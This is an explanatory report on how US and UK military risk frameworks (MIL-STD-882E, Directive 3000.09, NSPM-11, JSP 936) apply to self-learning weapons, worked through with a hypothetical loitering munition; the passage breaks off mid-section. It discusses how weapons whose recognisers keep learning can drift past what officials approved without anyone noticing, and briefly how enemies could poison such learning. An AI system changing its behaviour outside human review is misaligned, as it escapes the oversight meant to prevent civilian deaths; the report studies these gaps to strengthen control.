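# Risk management frameworks for military AI and their application to self-learning weapons

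## What a self-learning weapon is and how militaries assess risk

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition depends on what the weapon does, regardless of its technology, so a ship's gun that automatically fires on incoming missiles can qualify even if it follows rules that engineers wrote by hand decades ago.

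Many newer weapons rely on machine learning. To train a program to recognise a tank, engineers show it thousands of labelled images rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels. The result depends heavily on the examples, which can't cover everything on a battlefield. When the program encounters something unlike them, even its makers may be unable to predict its answer.

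A self-learning weapon is one whose behaviour in selecting or engaging targets keeps changing after fielding through its own use of data. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations, as opposed to tests or exercises. In offline learning, training ends before a version is released for use. In online learning, which lawyers often call in situ learning, training continues while the system operates.

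Armed forces manage the danger of their weapons through safety standards, testing, legal review and approval by senior officials. Most of these processes assume that troops will use the same weapon that was approved. Self-learning weapons violate this assumption, to a degree that depends partly on what they learn. If a weapon learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, some lawyers call this optimisation rather than modification, because the task (find the target and hit it) stays the same. This argument works fairly well for aiming but much less well for recognition, because a weapon that changes how it recognises tanks may start attacking different objects even though its task has not changed.

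### One munition and five ways to change it

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. In one hypothetical case, the munition's camera feeds a recogniser, a program trained to sort vehicles into tanks and everything else, and the munition attacks whatever the recogniser labels a tank. The enemy then covers its tanks with tyres, and the recogniser stops finding them. The tyres come from a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a West Point symposium in May 2025. Two US Army officers describe it in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post for the Lieber Institute, West Point's institute on the law of war. They think such a weapon sometimes needs an update within hours.

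The army could leave the recogniser unchanged and warn its crews, but the recogniser's accuracy could still fall. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how accuracy decays when conditions in a conflict move away from those in the training data, for instance because soldiers change their uniforms. Engineers call this growing mismatch "drift".

It could also send pictures of tyre-covered tanks back to the developer, who retrains the recogniser, tests it and issues a new version to every unit. This is offline learning, repeated as often as the enemy's tactics require.

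When a fleet pools its learning, each drone or ground station sends its recordings, or the parameter adjustments it has computed from them, to a shared model, and the merged model goes back to the whole fleet. This learning is offline if a person tests and releases every merged version, and online if merging and release run automatically.

A single unit might instead adjust its own recogniser in flight, for example when a heat sensor indicates a tank engine under an unfamiliar shape. A one-way munition's first attack destroys it along with anything it has learnt, so onboard learning matters mainly during long flights, for munitions that return unused, and for reusable drones. Units that survive will have learnt from different situations and will come to behave differently, which is known as fleet divergence.

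The last kind of change does not require the military user to retrain anything. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written or spoken instructions, and an agent is such a model connected to tools and often to a stored memory. If the agent keeps notes from earlier missions and reads them before the next one, it can make a different choice even though its parameters are the same. A supplier can also replace the model without changing the interface.

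| Kind of change | Who decides that new behaviour enters use | Do units of one type stay alike? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody, though performance can still drift | Yes |
| Periodic central retraining | The developer and the programme office, version by version | Yes, once every unit has the update |
| Learning pooled across a fleet | A person for each version, or an automatic release rule | Mostly, and they share any error |
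| Learning on board one unit | Nobody, once the function is on | No |
| Language-model agent | Memory changes through use; the supplier decides on updates | Only with the same memory and model version |

Automatic pooling, learning on board and an agent's memory make a weapon self-learning under the definition above. A supplier's update strictly does not, because the weapon has not used its own data. The table includes updates because they can also leave the user with a weapon that no longer behaves as it did when it was approved.

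Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scarcer for the lower rows of the table. Fixed software and centrally issued updates are ordinary practice in fielded weapons. Frequent retraining of an autonomous weapon's targeting is harder to document. The officers writing for the Lieber Institute describe a persistent cycle of innovation and counter-innovation in Ukraine, but they treat its combination with widespread autonomous weapons as a future development. No well-documented public case shows a fielded weapon that retrains its own target recogniser in operation, or a fleet that pools what it learns and updates itself with the result. The legal literature discusses learning in operation as a capability of future weapons. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, since an army that had one would have good reasons to keep it secret.

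Language models were moving into military use by April 2025, when *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) called their integration nascent. By then, Anthropic had partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to its model Claude, and OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Boulanin lists only potential uses inside weapons: recognising scenes, turning spoken orders into executable plans, and replanning a mission when conditions change. Giving an agency access to a model is also different from putting a model on board a weapon to pick targets. There is no documented case in which an agent's memory or a supplier's update changed what a fielded weapon attacked.

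### The risk cycle and MIL-STD-882E

Military safety engineers identify hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, and reduce the risk where they can. Before the system operates, a named official must formally accept the remaining risk, known as residual risk, in a step called risk acceptance. The engineers then monitor the system in service and repeat the process when something changes.

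The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012) sets out the American version of this cycle and covers hardware and software from design to disposal. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, and risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Because the harm must be unintentional, killing an enemy tank crew is not a mishap, since that is the munition's purpose, but killing the occupants of a delivery van is.

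The department addressed civilian harm more explicitly in September 2023, in an amendment called Change 1. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the additions, which include a definition of civilian harm and an instruction to record requirements for mitigating it alongside a programme's other safety requirements. The amendment carried out part of a wider plan on civilian harm, under which safety reviews were to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch.

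Change 1 still appears to be the current text. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists it as active and most current, and the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to 882E. A successor has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said an 882F would follow only if the group recommended a revision and the department's standardisation council approved it. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, the US defence industry association, had already pointed out that 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

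The working group had also looked for a non-government standard to replace 882E. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates and found one worth a full evaluation, but rejected it partly because it didn't require a risk matrix or approval before exposing people to a hazard. Both requirements are central to how the department handles risk and matter for a weapon that learns.

**Severity.** The scale has four categories, and the worst consequence decides which applies.

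- Catastrophic (1) covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical (2) covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss from $1 million up to $10 million.
- Marginal (3) covers an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss from $100,000 up to $1 million.
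- Negligible (4) covers anything smaller.

The scale's use of lost working days reflects its origin in accident prevention. It also has no step above a single death, so killing one motorist and killing everyone on a full bus receive the same rating unless a programme gets formal approval to use its own definitions.

**Probability** has five levels for a live hazard, from Frequent to Improbable, and a sixth, Eliminated, for a hazard that no longer exists. Programmes should use representative frequency data where they have it, and verbal descriptions otherwise. An optional appendix gives example figures, which appear below with the risk level for each combination of severity and probability.

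| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): from 1 in 1,000 to below 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): from 1 in 1 million to below 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
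| Improbable (E): below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A probability means little without its denominator, which may be missile firings, flight hours, years of service or the life of one item. The thresholds are also less scientific than they look, because a committee chose them, according to a 2005 speaker whose slides NDIA keeps online. The one-in-a-million threshold came from the munitions world, where it had seemed out of reach. The scale has too few levels to move by a factor of ten each time, so the "remote" level covers everything from a thousandth to a millionth.

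The Department of Defense ranks measures for reducing risk by effectiveness. The most effective is to eliminate the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, adding engineered safety features, and adding warning devices. Procedures and training rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where the outcome could be Catastrophic or Critical. For the munition, an independent link that lets an operator abort the dive ranks well above a line in the manual about civilian traffic.

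The level of the remaining risk determines who may accept it. MIL-STD-882E relies on a separate instruction to name these officials, and that instruction's engineering rules have since moved to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). The acquisition executive of the service concerned accepts High risks. An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the manager of the individual programme accepts Medium and Low risks. A representative of the users must also formally agree to the acceptance of High and Serious risks. The Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) changed the title of its program executive officers to portfolio acquisition executives from 4 July 2026.

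Software gets extra treatment because, in the standard's own reasoning, the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers therefore look at how much control the software has, using five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in to prevent the mishap.
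2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or the software displays a warning on which an operator must act at once.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another control must complete the command, with independent backups for each hazardous condition.
4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing.
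5. No safety impact.

The category and the severity determine a criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. At index 1, the programme must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If it skips any of this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek acceptance of a High risk.

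### Rating an attack on a civilian vehicle

The hazard is that the loitering munition's recogniser labels a civilian vehicle a tank and the munition attacks it. This would be an unintended engagement, meaning force against persons or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Boulanin illustrates accidents from poor technical performance with almost the same case, a civilian bus mistaken for a military vehicle. The cause may arise early in development. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, includes attacks on non-hostile targets among the hazards of bad training data in a ship-defence scenario.

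The hazard's severity is Catastrophic because people in the vehicle would probably die. Its probability is harder to estimate. As an invented example, suppose the developer simulates 10,000 missions with civilian vehicles in the search area, and the munition attacks one of the vehicles in two of those missions. The estimated probability is 0.0002 per mission, which is Remote. The standard rates this combination of severity and probability, written 1D, as a Serious risk. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two events, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 7 in 10,000, which is still Remote. An army that launched 5,000 of these munitions in similar conditions should expect about one such attack.

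The software's control category depends on the abort link. The recogniser is autonomous if no one can step in after launch, and semi-autonomous if an independent mechanism has enough time to stop the dive. Both categories give index 1 when the outcome is Catastrophic. The index becomes 2 only if a person must complete the attack command and the design has the backups that category 3 requires.

Once tyre-covered tanks appear, the developer retrains the recogniser on pictures of them. The new version detects these tanks, but it may also have learnt to treat stacked tyres as a sign of a tank, which would put a farm lorry carrying tyres at greater risk of attack. If wrongful attacks rise fivefold, to 1 in 1,000 missions, the probability moves from Remote to Occasional and the risk from Serious to High, and the decision whether to accept it passes to a more senior official. Retraining could equally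 lower the rate, particularly if the new pictures include plenty of local civilian traffic.

The probability entry becomes uncertain. Severity stays at Catastrophic because the warhead has not changed, and the recogniser's category and index stay the same because it has as much control over the weapon as before. Neither reflects whether the software will keep changing after its tests, so a frozen recogniser and one that rewrites itself every night can receive the same index and the same minimum list of safety work.

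With central retraining, the uncertainty can be brief because the developer reruns the 10,000 missions with the new version and reads off a new row. With online learning, the original two failures came from a version of the recogniser that no longer exists, and they become a little less relevant with each further adjustment.

Learning on board also makes risk harder to assess, because there is no longer a single probability to estimate. In a fleet of 100 munitions, for example, 99 might wrongly attack a civilian vehicle in 1 mission in 10,000, while the last, because of what it has learnt, would do so in about 1 in 100. The fleet average would still be about 2 in 10,000, well within the Remote row, but the last munition would be in the Probable row and its risk would be High.

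Freezing the recogniser would not keep the original figure valid either, because of the drift that Colijn and Podar describe. Civilians may start driving different vehicles, or fleeing along roads that were empty in the simulation. With a frozen weapon, only the surroundings change, so engineers can at least retest the same program against new conditions. With a self-learning weapon, the program changes at the same time as its surroundings, and each affects the other.

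Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense requires the programme office to keep looking for hazards throughout a system's life, to take account of changes in software, users and missions, and to seek a new acceptance if a known risk turns out to be higher than previously assessed. The standard counts computer data as part of software, so a shift in learnt parameters is a software change. Risk managers must have procedures that make them aware of changes, such as taking part in the configuration control process, where people decide which version of a system is approved. In practice, this is hard to apply to a recogniser that adjusts itself in flight, because no one submits its changes to that process. The official's acceptance, meanwhile, rests on a recorded configuration that the government keeps on file for the life of the system.

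An assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has the same weakness. An assurance case for the munition might claim that it will wrongly attack civilian vehicles in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions in a given region. Narrower claims about the recogniser, the abort link and the crews would support that claim, each with its own test results. The argument also assumes that the version in the air is the version that was tested, which usually needs no discussion. For a self-learning weapon, somebody would have to justify that assumption by showing that learning cannot push the weapon past the stated limit, or that someone would notice and stop it in time.

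## Treating learning as a modification under existing US rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) already requires the armed services to test any change made to an autonomous weapon after its first operational trials. If the changed weapon differs substantially from the approved one, three senior officials must approve it again. On one view, these rules are enough for self-learning weapons, because recognition software that retrains itself has changed, and the danger to people is the same whether an engineer or an algorithm made the change.

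The directive's text gives this view considerable support. The duty to test covers "any further changes to the system", with no exception for changes that come from learning. The department's ethical principles for AI, which apply to weapons through the directive, call for testing across a capability's entire life cycle. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new inputs, which shows that the drafters expected models to need new data. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, has read the rules this way too. Editions of its primer on autonomous weapons have given machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon and require it to be tested again.

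Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the job of revising the directive in 2022, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters meant the text to adapt to new technologies. Covering learning under the existing rules on modifications has some merit. Special rules for learning would give programme offices a reason to argue that their weapon doesn't learn, whereas a rule about modifications depends only on whether the weapon has changed. It also fits the services' existing duties, such as legal review of modified weapons and the reassessment of risk under MIL-STD-882E.

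The argument is convincing for central retraining, where a developer hands over a new version and somebody decides whether to release it. It gets weaker as fewer people take part in that process.

### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. The loitering munition is therefore autonomous, even though its crew launched it to hunt tanks. If the crew had first selected one formation on a screen, the same munition could have counted as semi-autonomous.

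The exclusions are cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapons. The exclusion of non-weapons matters most for learning. When a fleet pools what it learns, the model that changes may sit on a server far from the weapons, and a single targeting program may serve many weapons.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the definition with a drone or munition in mind, and that it should also cover software that selects targets and directs force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updating the definitions. The existing text probably suffices for the pooled recogniser, because loading the merged model onto a munition changes the munition, and the directive covers munitions. Software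 that only recommends targets to a person is harder to cover, because its recommendations could shift for months without anyone altering a weapon.

### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins when a programme moves from reducing technical risk to engineering the actual product. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

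At the development stage, these officials check whether commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over force, whether the weapon keeps to limits of time and area, and how the design accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check for testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want evidence, including results from realistic tests and proof that operators understand the system.

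Two of the fielding checks come close to addressing learning. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This monitoring works well for a frozen recogniser affected by drift, because all the listed changes occur outside the software. In a self-learning weapon, the software itself also changes. Monitoring only the data inputs would not show how they had changed the recogniser, even if the internal changes arguably arrive through those inputs.

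Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or saturation attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example jamming

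The exemptions do not remove the duty to test. If a ship's gun learnt from each missile it shot at, the navy would still have to test the changes, but the three senior officials would not need to review them.

Whether an exemption applies depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so it may not reflect what the weapon has learnt. Some homing munitions lock on only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. If the seeker learnt to respond to more kinds of vehicle, the same tactics would protect bystanders less well, but the munition would formally remain semi-autonomous because its intended use would be the same.

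In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review requirements. Under the superseded version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the waiver could not cover legal review. The 2023 text drops that exception, but the services must still carry out legal reviews and test changes, because those requirements appear in separate parts of the directive that the waiver does not cover. A munition fielded under a waiver would therefore still need tests when its recogniser changed. LawAI lists an autonomous weapons waiver policy among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026.

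Little is public about how officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, so there is no public precedent for how large a change must be before a weapon goes back to the senior officials.

### When a changed weapon needs approval again

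Under paragraph 1.2.c, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new senior reviews if it differs substantially in its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets, or expected enemy countermeasures, "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

Suppose the developer retrains the munition's recogniser to find tanks covered with tyres. The mission, environment and target set are unchanged. The countermeasure is new, but an official might decide that tyres are a form of improvised camouflage, which the original approval already allowed for. Reasonable people could disagree about this, but they would at least have a version number and a test report to refer to.

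The directive's glossary does not define "algorithms", so it is unclear whether learning on board modifies them. An engineer might use the word for the method by which the recogniser processes images and adjusts itself. Learning changes the parameters but not that method, so it would never alter the algorithm. The word might instead mean the whole trained program, in which case every adjustment alters the algorithm and only the size of the change is in dispute. The second reading is better for safety because the trained program determines what the munition attacks, but the text does not require it.

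The word "intended" also causes trouble. If the recogniser starts to mistake farm lorries carrying tyres for tanks, the intended targets are still tanks. The target part of the re-approval test compares the intended targets before and after the change, so this error would not trigger it, even though much of the directive exists to prevent the unintended engagements that would follow.

The directive's test can catch slow change because it compares the weapon with the version that officials approved, not with the previous night's version. If a recogniser updates every night and each update changes its answer on 1 test image in 200, no single update looks substantial. After 100 nights, its answers could differ from the approved version's on up to half the images. The test would detect that difference, but someone would have to keep a copy of the approved version and run the comparison.

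Whether learning triggers re-approval then depends largely on how officials describe the scope of an approval. The directive allows them to approve a munition on condition that its wrongful-attack rate stays below a stated figure, so any learning that pushed the rate above that figure would put the munition outside the scope. It also allows them to approve "a munition whose recogniser adapts to enemy camouflage". Almost any later version would fit that description, so few would need re-approval.

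Timing is also a problem, because approval is supposed to come before fielding, and a self-learning weapon can change afterwards. The directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review starts when someone proposes a system, or a modification of one, for development or fielding, but nobody proposes the adjustment a recogniser makes in flight. A strict reader could conclude that the munition must stop operating as soon as it has changed substantially, and wait for its reviews. That reading is coherent, but it makes the modification rule work by halting the learning, and someone still has to notice when the change has become substantial.

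### Operating states and the testing of changes

The duty to test is broader than the duty to seek approval, and it offers the best support for treating learning as a modification. Section 3 of the directive requires the services to verify and test any change made after initial operational test and evaluation (the trials in which troops first use a new weapon in realistic conditions) to make sure that it has not degraded "critical safety features". They should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this work.

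The 2012 version was more specific, calling for a regression test, which is repeated to check whether a change has damaged something that worked before. The 2023 version instead refers to the "best-available" means and methods, and gives the chief tester more say over what testing a change needs. Lawfare describes the 2023 update as not very different in substance from the original, and most of this section supports that view. The newer wording has an advantage for learning software because a fixed set of old test cases may miss a new kind of error, but it also leaves more room to do less testing.

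The testers must look especially for new "operating states". The glossary defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, and a state transition matrix as a matrix that describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. A simple invented matrix for the loitering munition might have four states. "Yes" means that the munition can move directly from the state on the left to the state at the top.

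| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |
| Abort | No | No | No | – |

If engineers added a state in which the munition returns to base, the chief tester could direct extra tests of its behaviour in that state. If they allowed it to go straight from transit to attack, the matrix would change, and the whole weapon might need another round of operational testing. This approach is sensible for conventional software, where dangerous surprises often come from a system entering a mode at the wrong moment.

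Learning can make the munition more dangerous without changing the table. Suppose the recogniser, with parameters *w*, gives each image *x* a score *f*(*x*, *w*), and the munition moves from search to attack when the score reaches 0.9. A lorry carrying tyres scores 0.62 with the approved parameters. After a week of learning has changed *w*, the same lorry scores 0.93. The munition now attacks the lorry, although its four states and the permitted moves between them are the same.

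The directive's definition of an operating state could be read broadly enough to cover learning, because a recogniser's parameters are a vector and reflect something about the system's status. On this reading, each adjustment to the parameters produces a new state that testers must characterise. A recogniser can have millions of parameters and adjust them many times in a flight, so nobody could test every state. This reading would therefore amount to a ban on learning in operation, which the drafters presumably did not intend, since they did not mention one.

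Engineers could also fill the matrix with probabilities instead of yes and no. If it recorded how often the munition goes from search to attack when civilian vehicles are nearby, it would show a rise in wrongful attacks like the one in the earlier retraining example. This would be a better tool for learning systems, and the directive does not rule it out, though the definition refers to the "ability" to move between states, which suggests something closer to the yes-or-no table. The probabilities would have to come from tests, too, so engineers could not tell from the matrix alone when to run them.

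The general duty to test any change still applies, whether or not the change creates a new state. But that testing is meant to check critical safety features, which the glossary does not define either. The munition's abort link is clearly one, and the munition's ability to tell a lorry from a tank ought to be another. A programme office that left out the second could confirm that the abort link still works and pass a new version that kills people by mistaking a lorry for a tank.

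No provision of the directive mentions machine learning. It refers often to AI without defining it, and requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Its references to reprogramming fit a developer who retrains a model and sends out the result, but they are much harder to apply to a weapon that retrains itself.

### Noticing a change that nobody made

The directive requires the service or agency that owns a weapon to arrange monitoring, in coordination with the research under secretary and the chief tester. This monitoring is meant to identify when changes to "the system design or operational environment" call for more tests.

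The existing US rules leave out most of what a self-learning weapon would need. They do not specify how often someone must compare the current recogniser with the approved one, how far it may change, or which named person in the unit must report a change. It is doubtful whether learnt parameters count as part of the "system design", since the designers chose to let them vary. Crews are entitled to clear feedback on the system's status, but a display that reads "searching" would look the same before and after the recogniser learnt to mistake lorries for tanks.

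The department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review when a service or agency asks. Horowitz described the group to DefenseScoop as a clearing house for people with questions about the systems they are developing. This arrangement is useful for deliberate upgrades, but an automatic update does not prompt anyone to ask.

Recent evidence on monitoring is thin but discouraging. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four reported that their requirements did not align with the Defense Department's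 responsible AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and not from Directive 3000.09. The ten projects are a small share of the more than 300 under way at the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, if a project's own official doesn't know whether it will be monitored, anyone else is unlikely to have a detailed plan for spotting learnt changes.

Staffing may matter as much as the wording of the rules. The division that helps to teach the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Much of the testing of changes depends on direction from the chief tester, whose office may also have fewer resources. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Self-learning weapons would increase the number of changes to test while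 the capacity to test them shrank.

### Guidance outside the directive

The directive leaves many of the methods to other documents. In December 2024 the department issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook followed in February 2025 on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, meaning the engineering tests that mostly precede trials with troops. Such guidance matters because "appropriate" testing of a change means little until somebody decides what data to collect and how many trials to run. But a manual implements policy set by directives, and a guidebook is only advisory, so neither can settle whether three senior officials must review a recogniser again.

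A more relevant rule, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, took effect on 8 September 2026 and concerns programmers who use AI to write or modify code. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The rule probably does not cover parameters that a munition learns in flight, because they are not code that anyone adds to a codebase. A person would therefore have to approve an AI tool's changes to ten lines of the munition's abort logic, but no equally explicit rule applies when the munition rewrites its own recogniser.

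The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) in 2023 to help teams think through a broader range of risks: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. A team could use it early on to ask what a learning function might do to people outside the test range. However, the guide is voluntary, and no approval under Directive 3000.09 depends on it.

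The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly addresses self-learning. It says states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded in self-learning or continuously updating military AI. This is almost the same as the directive's standard for testing changes, which is good evidence that American officials thought of learning as a modification. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and it accepts monitoring as sufficient where the directive calls for verification and testing. Monitoring a weapon in use may reveal a dangerous change only after the weapon has acted on it.

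### NSPM-11 and the ordered update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (formerly the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum left the existing directive in force until the update, but it rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and the associated guidance, which included a framework of minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI. The privacy group EPIC described the memorandum as removing guardrails in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

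The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. An unpublished revision could exist, and the memorandum separately called for a classified annex.

NSPM-11 adds a rule that directly affects weapons that change. National security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, degrade it or prevent its use without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Liang recounts that the company had refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

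If the contract works as intended, this rule would stop a supplier from replacing the model behind a weapon's onboard language-model agent, with the interface unchanged, without telling the army first. The rule does not cover changes that the weapon makes itself, because the weapon is neither a company nor an adversary. It also leaves unclear what "materially" means. The same difficulty arises in a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, which bars repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk.

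The reference to adversaries might apply more widely than intended. A weapon that learns from what it sees in battle learns partly from what the enemy shows it, so an enemy could stage misleading scenes to corrupt the recogniser's training, a tactic known as data poisoning. On a literal reading, the enemy would then have the ability to modify the weapon materially without the government's approval, which agencies must prevent. The passage reads more like a response to hacking and supplier control than a considered policy on learning, so calling it a prohibition would be a stretch, but anyone who wanted to field such a weapon would still need to address it.

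The memorandum also calls for AI that agencies can steer and control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It requires systems to be "designed to be" controllable, while the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to assuring that fielded systems are controllable. The difference matters little for a fixed weapon, but a weapon that learns could meet the design standard when approved and no longer behave controllably a month later. The fact sheet's wording would therefore suit the new directive better.

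Congress may act first. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's review process into law, while the House committee's version would order an update but leave more to the Pentagon. Putting the existing review into law would not clarify what "substantially" means. Two other provisions in the Senate bill could do more to expose unnoticed changes. One would require weapons to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, and the other would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such records, an analyst could see that a munition had begun to score lorries as tanks before it hit a lorry. The bill was still unresolved in mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending.

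## Stopping learning before use and approving each version

Many of the problems with the American modification rules disappear if a weapon cannot change between approvals. Under this approach, an army may retrain a weapon as often as it likes, even weekly, provided that learning stops before use and somebody tests and approves each frozen version. The loitering munition would still record sensor data, but the recordings would not affect its behaviour until people released a new version trained on them.

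The best argument for stopping a weapon's learning before use is that crews launch the same program that was tested. If it made 2 wrongful attacks in 10,000 simulated missions, that result will still describe the program they launch tomorrow and in three months, even if battlefield conditions come to differ from those in the tests.

A frozen version also helps after an accident. Investigators can run the version that attacked a farm lorry on the recorded camera images and reproduce the mistake. They can then edit the tyres out of the images, or change the light, to see what caused it. If the recogniser had been learning in flight, they would need its exact parameters at the moment of the attack, which a one-way munition destroys along with itself. Even if investigators can reproduce an error, they may not be able to explain it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence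 (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision in human terms, and relies on testing instead.

Freezing the program also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. An official who signs for version 14 accepts the risk of a specific program with known test results. If the weapon then changes its own program and kills a lorry driver, the official can plausibly say that they were never shown the version that was running.

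A freeze has to cover everything that shapes the weapon's choices, including a language-model agent's notes and the score at which the munition attacks. JSP 936 covers this quite well because it counts data as part of software and requires teams to keep all data that influences an AI's output under configuration control, which would include an agent's notes.

### The release cycle

JSP 936 describes MLOps, a common way of organising releases in which a team trains a model, verifies it, releases it, monitors it and gathers data for the next round. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the same practice for aviation and wants strict version control, so that only tested and approved models are used in operations. For the munition and the tyre-covered tanks, the cycle would go roughly as follows.

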